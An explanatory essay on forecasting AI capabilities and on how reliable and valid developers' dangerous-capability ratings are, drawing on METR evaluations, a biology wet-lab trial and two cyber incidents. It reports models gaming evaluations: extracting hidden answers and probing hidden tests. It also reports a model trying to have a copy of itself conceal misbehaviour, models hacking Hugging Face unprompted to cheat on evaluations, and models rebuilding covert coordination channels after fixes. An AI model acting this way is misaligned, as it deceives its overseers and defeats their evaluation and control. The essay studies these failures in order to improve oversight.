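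Some recent forecasts proved too low within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* records an early 2026 forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The next month, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By May, with more than half the year left, METR's best estimate was at least 16 hours, so the lower part of the forecast range was out of date. The median could still turn out to be right.

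According to Zvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% this year. METR then examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

This estimate bears on one of Anthropic's thresholds, the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said its models had not reached this threshold. Cotra thinks they have, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

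The disagreement depends partly on whether the threshold counts the whole speed-up or only the part due to AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If progress is 2 times as fast overall, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. Counting the whole speed-up puts Anthropic at the threshold. In both cases METR's range extends well to either side, so Anthropic may already have crossed it, and wording the threshold more precisely would not remove that uncertainty.

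Outsiders can't properly check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. The estimate also applies only to abilities that are easy to measure, which are the ones where AI has improved fastest.

Forecasts of the next step differ even more. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. He considers progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development. Naam cites the same scenario as a forecast that is far too fast. Zvi compares the scenario with the speed of AI research at Anthropic, while Naam compares it with the length of real tasks that agents finish at OpenAI. Both could be right for a while if AI speeds up research mainly by doing many short tasks while people still handle the long ones.

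## Testing whether the ratings are reliable and valid

A forecast of when models will cross a threshold is useful only if assessors can tell whether a model has crossed it. A rating is reliable if other assessors, or the same ones on another day, would give the model the same level. It is valid if the model actually fits that level's description. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, for example if assessors consistently place models one level too high.

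| Property | Question | A study that would test it | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | Would other assessors choose the same level? | Several teams separately rate the same models from the same evidence | Studies of smaller judgements, apparently none of a developer's threshold |
| Stability on repetition | Would a second assessment give the same level? | Repeat the whole assessment with new tasks and new testers | A study of a scale for engineering quality |
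| Construct validity | Does the scale measure what it names? | Compare it with tests of the same capability and of different ones | Many studies of benchmarks, few of levels |
| Predictive validity | Do higher ratings go with more uplift or harm? | Rate many models before release, then measure what people achieve with them | Single trials and incidents |

### Agreement between assessors

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same decision about a model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) adds that experts should agree on the threshold when they design the evaluation, rather than debate it once the results are in.

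Simply counting how often assessors agree makes them look better than they are, because most models are below the threshold. Suppose two evaluators each place 90% of models below it. Even if they picked those models at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

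Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two evaluators agree on 90% of models but would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Experts can agree well on narrow questions. In *FUSE* (2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 50 transcripts for how well a model's defences held and 50 responses for harmfulness, without knowing which model had written them. The kappa for their verdicts was 0.71 on defences and 0.68 on harmfulness. An automated judge ranked the items in roughly the same order, but its average scores were 24 and 18 points higher than the experts', respectively. A developer that set its alert at a fixed score could therefore get different results from the experts and the judge.

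Experts agree less when they have to estimate real-world risk from a test result. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told cybersecurity experts which task was the hardest that a hypothetical model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The experts then estimated how likely a criminal group with that model would be to create working malware, against a baseline of 25% without AI. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises, but individual estimates varied widely. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

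Lack of experience with the harm may explain part of this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds and found that they disagreed more about the severity of risks that have no historical record to calibrate against, including dangerous capabilities.

### Stability when someone repeats the assessment

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tested the stability of a 0-to-7 scale for how well developers have engineered an AI agent. Language models judged 30 published agents. When they judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same. When the researchers changed the evidence the models saw, only 11 of 22 results stayed the same.

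The first result is less impressive than it looks because there was little room for the results to differ. Of the 18 agents that received a level, 17 were at level 1, and another 12 agents remained undecided. The second result is closer to what would happen if another team assessed a dangerous capability, since that team would choose its own tests, prompts and tools. The scale's wording also matters, as the trial of the RAIL classifier showed when the same thesis moved by three levels.

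A confidence interval can partly replace a repeat assessment, because it estimates how much a result would vary with a different sample of similar tasks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If a threshold were set at three hours, the best estimate would put the model below it, but the range would include values above it. Readers who saw only the model's level would not know that it might have crossed the threshold.

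Such ranges are rare. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Do the tests measure what they name?

The same review was mainly about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to. Just over half of the benchmark papers (53.4%) gave any evidence of it. Nearly half of the definitions that papers gave for the ability they were testing were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

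The choice of questions can also distort a result. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam for students without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't show how well it would do with larger numbers. A cyber test assembled from old student competitions could mislead in the same way if real networks differ from the exercises.

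The review's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement was only moderate (average kappa 0.52).

Even a good capability test doesn't check the threat model, which links the capability to the harm. If the threat model is wrong about which skill is the bottleneck, a developer can measure that skill perfectly and still misjudge the danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 25% for third-party validation of its threat models, because outside experts contribute information but the company's own Safety Advisory Group approves the result.

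### Separate dangers or one general ability?

If a biology scale measures something specific to biology, its results should correlate more strongly with those of other biology tests than with those of programming or mathematics tests. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Squaring these figures suggests that two tests share roughly 62% of their variation within a category and 46% across categories, so a test's subject makes some difference, but less than its name would lead readers to expect.

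Other analyses find a strong general factor too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reproduces the results of 39 benchmarks well with a single number per model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that one component accounted for about 71% of the variation in chat models' scores on tests of ability. Scores on many tests that their makers presented as measures of safety correlated with the same component.

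Part of this pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones, as Epoch AI warns. An invented example shows how strong the effect can be:

| Model | Biology score | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 10 | 20 |
| Old model B | 20 | 10 |
| New model C | 80 | 90 |
| New model D | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, the biology and cyber scores have a correlation of 0.96. Yet within each generation, the model that is better at biology is worse at cyber, so the two scores are not interchangeable when choosing between models C and D.

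Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in benchmark results is largely a stand-in for model size. A statistical model that separated size from ability was better at predicting results on unseen benchmarks. Researchers disagree on how many abilities underlie the results. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three underlying factors and another that found only one.

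A domain rating can be correct even if general ability explains most of it, since a generally able model may be more dangerous in biology. But high ratings in three domains are then partly three measurements of the same general ability. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers who compare a new model with an older one choose tests because they correlate with broad capability. This is an efficient way to show that a weak model is not dangerous, but it could miss a model trained specifically for biology that is mediocre at everything else.

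OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. This difference doesn't settle whether the scales measure separate capabilities, because the two Critical thresholds may not be equally hard to reach. Comparing models of similar age and general ability would provide better evidence. If those with higher biology scores also gave people more help in a laboratory, the biology scale would be measuring something beyond general ability.

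### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

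The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 4.2 months, that gap equals about 19 months of progress. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

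A smaller invented example shows how the rule for counting cheating changes the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeding honestly in four, failing in three and cheating in three. Its success rate is 40%, below the 50% line, if cheating counts as failure, but 57% if the testers discard those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success.

Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model steals the answer has a flaw. Counting them as successes overstates the model's engineering ability, because it has not shown that it can do the assigned work. Counting them as failures may understate that ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The right rule also depends on what is being rated, since breaking into the scoring system is a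 failure at software engineering but demonstrates cyber skill.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. This is reasonable when the main test fails, but an assessor who assumes that a model follows the trend will struggle to notice one that is far above it.

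METR's judgement was also not fully independent of the developer, OpenAI, which had to approve the report before publication. METR wrote that it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Weak elicitation, ceilings and recognised tests

Weak elicitation lowers a score, whereas cheating can raise or lower it depending on the scoring rule. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. But the models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so the novices were not using them to their full ability. Whether this makes the result too low depends on the threat model. The test should include clumsy use if the question is what novices can do today, but it underestimates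 the danger if the question is what they could do after a year of practice.

Like the undefended cyber ranges, biology tests that models have saturated can no longer be used to show that a model is safe. A researcher who co-authored the wet-lab trial described below points out in an article for METR (2026) that developers used to rule out risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on benchmarks. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A model that outscores experts isn't necessarily dangerous, but developers can no longer use that argument to rule out the risk.

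A model that recognises it is being tested could also distort the results, by deliberately doing badly on a capability test or by behaving better than it would elsewhere. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

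METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was so easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR may become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR says that determining whether a cleaner test result reflects better behaviour or hidden misbehaviour requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

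### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to check a biology rating is to see what people achieve with the model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a precautionary High rating in biology. At the time, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues were running a randomised trial of other leading models from that period, which they reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

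The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, which is fairly close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them written procedures or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

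| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the main ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

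Other measures were more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people reached the step in the AI group than in the comparison group for 21 of them. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

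Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that novices in the trial would succeed 27% of the time with AI and 12% without it. They overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much AI would help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

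### Why one trial does not settle the rating

Nine successes in total are too few to rule out a large effect. The results are only about 2.6 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the chance of success. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should still give the doubling a probability of about 28%. Under the cost rule for precautionary ratings, a probability of a few per cent can justify safeguards.

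Researchers would need a larger trial, with roughly 300 people in each group (about four times as many as took part), to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. They would also need a clearer threshold, because OpenAI's doesn't specify whether such a doubling would count.

The trial may have underestimated how much AI could help a determined person. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Later models may also give better advice.

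In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the process into separate tasks and simplified some of them. The trial also tested only novices. A model that gives novices little help might still help a trained team design something new, which is closer to OpenAI's Critical level.

The trial shows that written tests are a poor guide to laboratory success. In Zhang's study, AI multiplied accuracy on computer-based problems about fourfold, while the upper limit on its effect in a typical laboratory task was about 2.6-fold. A developer that relies on written questions is therefore likely to overestimate how much its model helps novices in practice. An overestimate is acceptable as a reason for precaution, but it is weak evidence that the model has crossed the threshold.

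Testing predictive validity would require comparing several models with different ratings in the same trial. METR's author suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks still predict real performance. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, but most of the cost was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. The time a trial takes is a harder problem, because companies launched four new frontier models while this one was running.

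Even a clear effect in the laboratory would not mean a proportional increase in harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants expected that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

### Two cyber incidents

Real incidents offer a rough check on cyber ratings. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. People chose the targets, AI did most of the technical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

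The campaign could not confirm or contradict a cyber rating because the model had none, but it did reveal a gap in the scale. Anthropic's policy at the time had formal thresholds for weapons and AI research and listed cyber operations only as a danger to study further.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test, since OpenAI did rate its models for cybersecurity. At the time, it had rated none of them above High. Nobody had told the models to attack the company. According to CSIS, they found a previously unknown flaw, gained greater privileges and moved between systems until they reached information that would help them cheat on their evaluation.

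The attack fits the High level, but it also resembles the self-directed attacks that count as Critical. Which level fits better depends on how well protected Hugging Face was and how new the method was. Whatever the formal rating, OpenAI later said it had underestimated the model before the attack.

There were signs weeks earlier. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training that had accidentally been given impossible tasks used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but the agents rebuilt their communication channel within days. A rating based only on planned tests would have left out this evidence.

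Two incidents can't show whether higher ratings generally go with more harm. They became known because something went wrong, and nobody has published how often similarly rated models ran without trouble. The damage to Hugging Face was also far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The attack therefore provides evidence about what the models could do, but little about how often that ability leads to a catastrophe.

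### Why a precautionary rating is hard to refute

"We cannot rule out High" is a claim about the developer's evidence as much as about the model. The rating can be defended as correct if an attack follows and as a sensible precaution if none does. Refuting it would require showing that the model was below the threshold and that the developer could have known this, which takes better tests than the ones that left the question open.

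Safeguards make the check harder still, because a high rating triggers measures that prevent the harm it warns about. In this invented example, the model rated High is five times as useful to attackers:

| | Model below High | Model rated High |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share stopped by safeguards | 0% | 90% |
| Success rate of the remaining attempts | 2% | 10% |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 10 |

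Comparing the number of attacks would be fair only with the safeguards off, as in the biology trial. With them on, the attack counts alone would make the model rated High look safer and the scale look reversed. Records of blocked requests can help, but they show only what people wanted to do, not whether they would have succeeded.

Publishing a probability with each precautionary rating would also make the ratings testable. Suppose a company gives ten models a 30% chance each of being over a threshold, and later trials with better elicitation find that none was. If the estimates were accurate and the cases independent, this would happen only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so outsiders would have good reason to think the company too cautious. Successive models from one developer are seldom independent, so in practice outsiders would need results from more than ten models.
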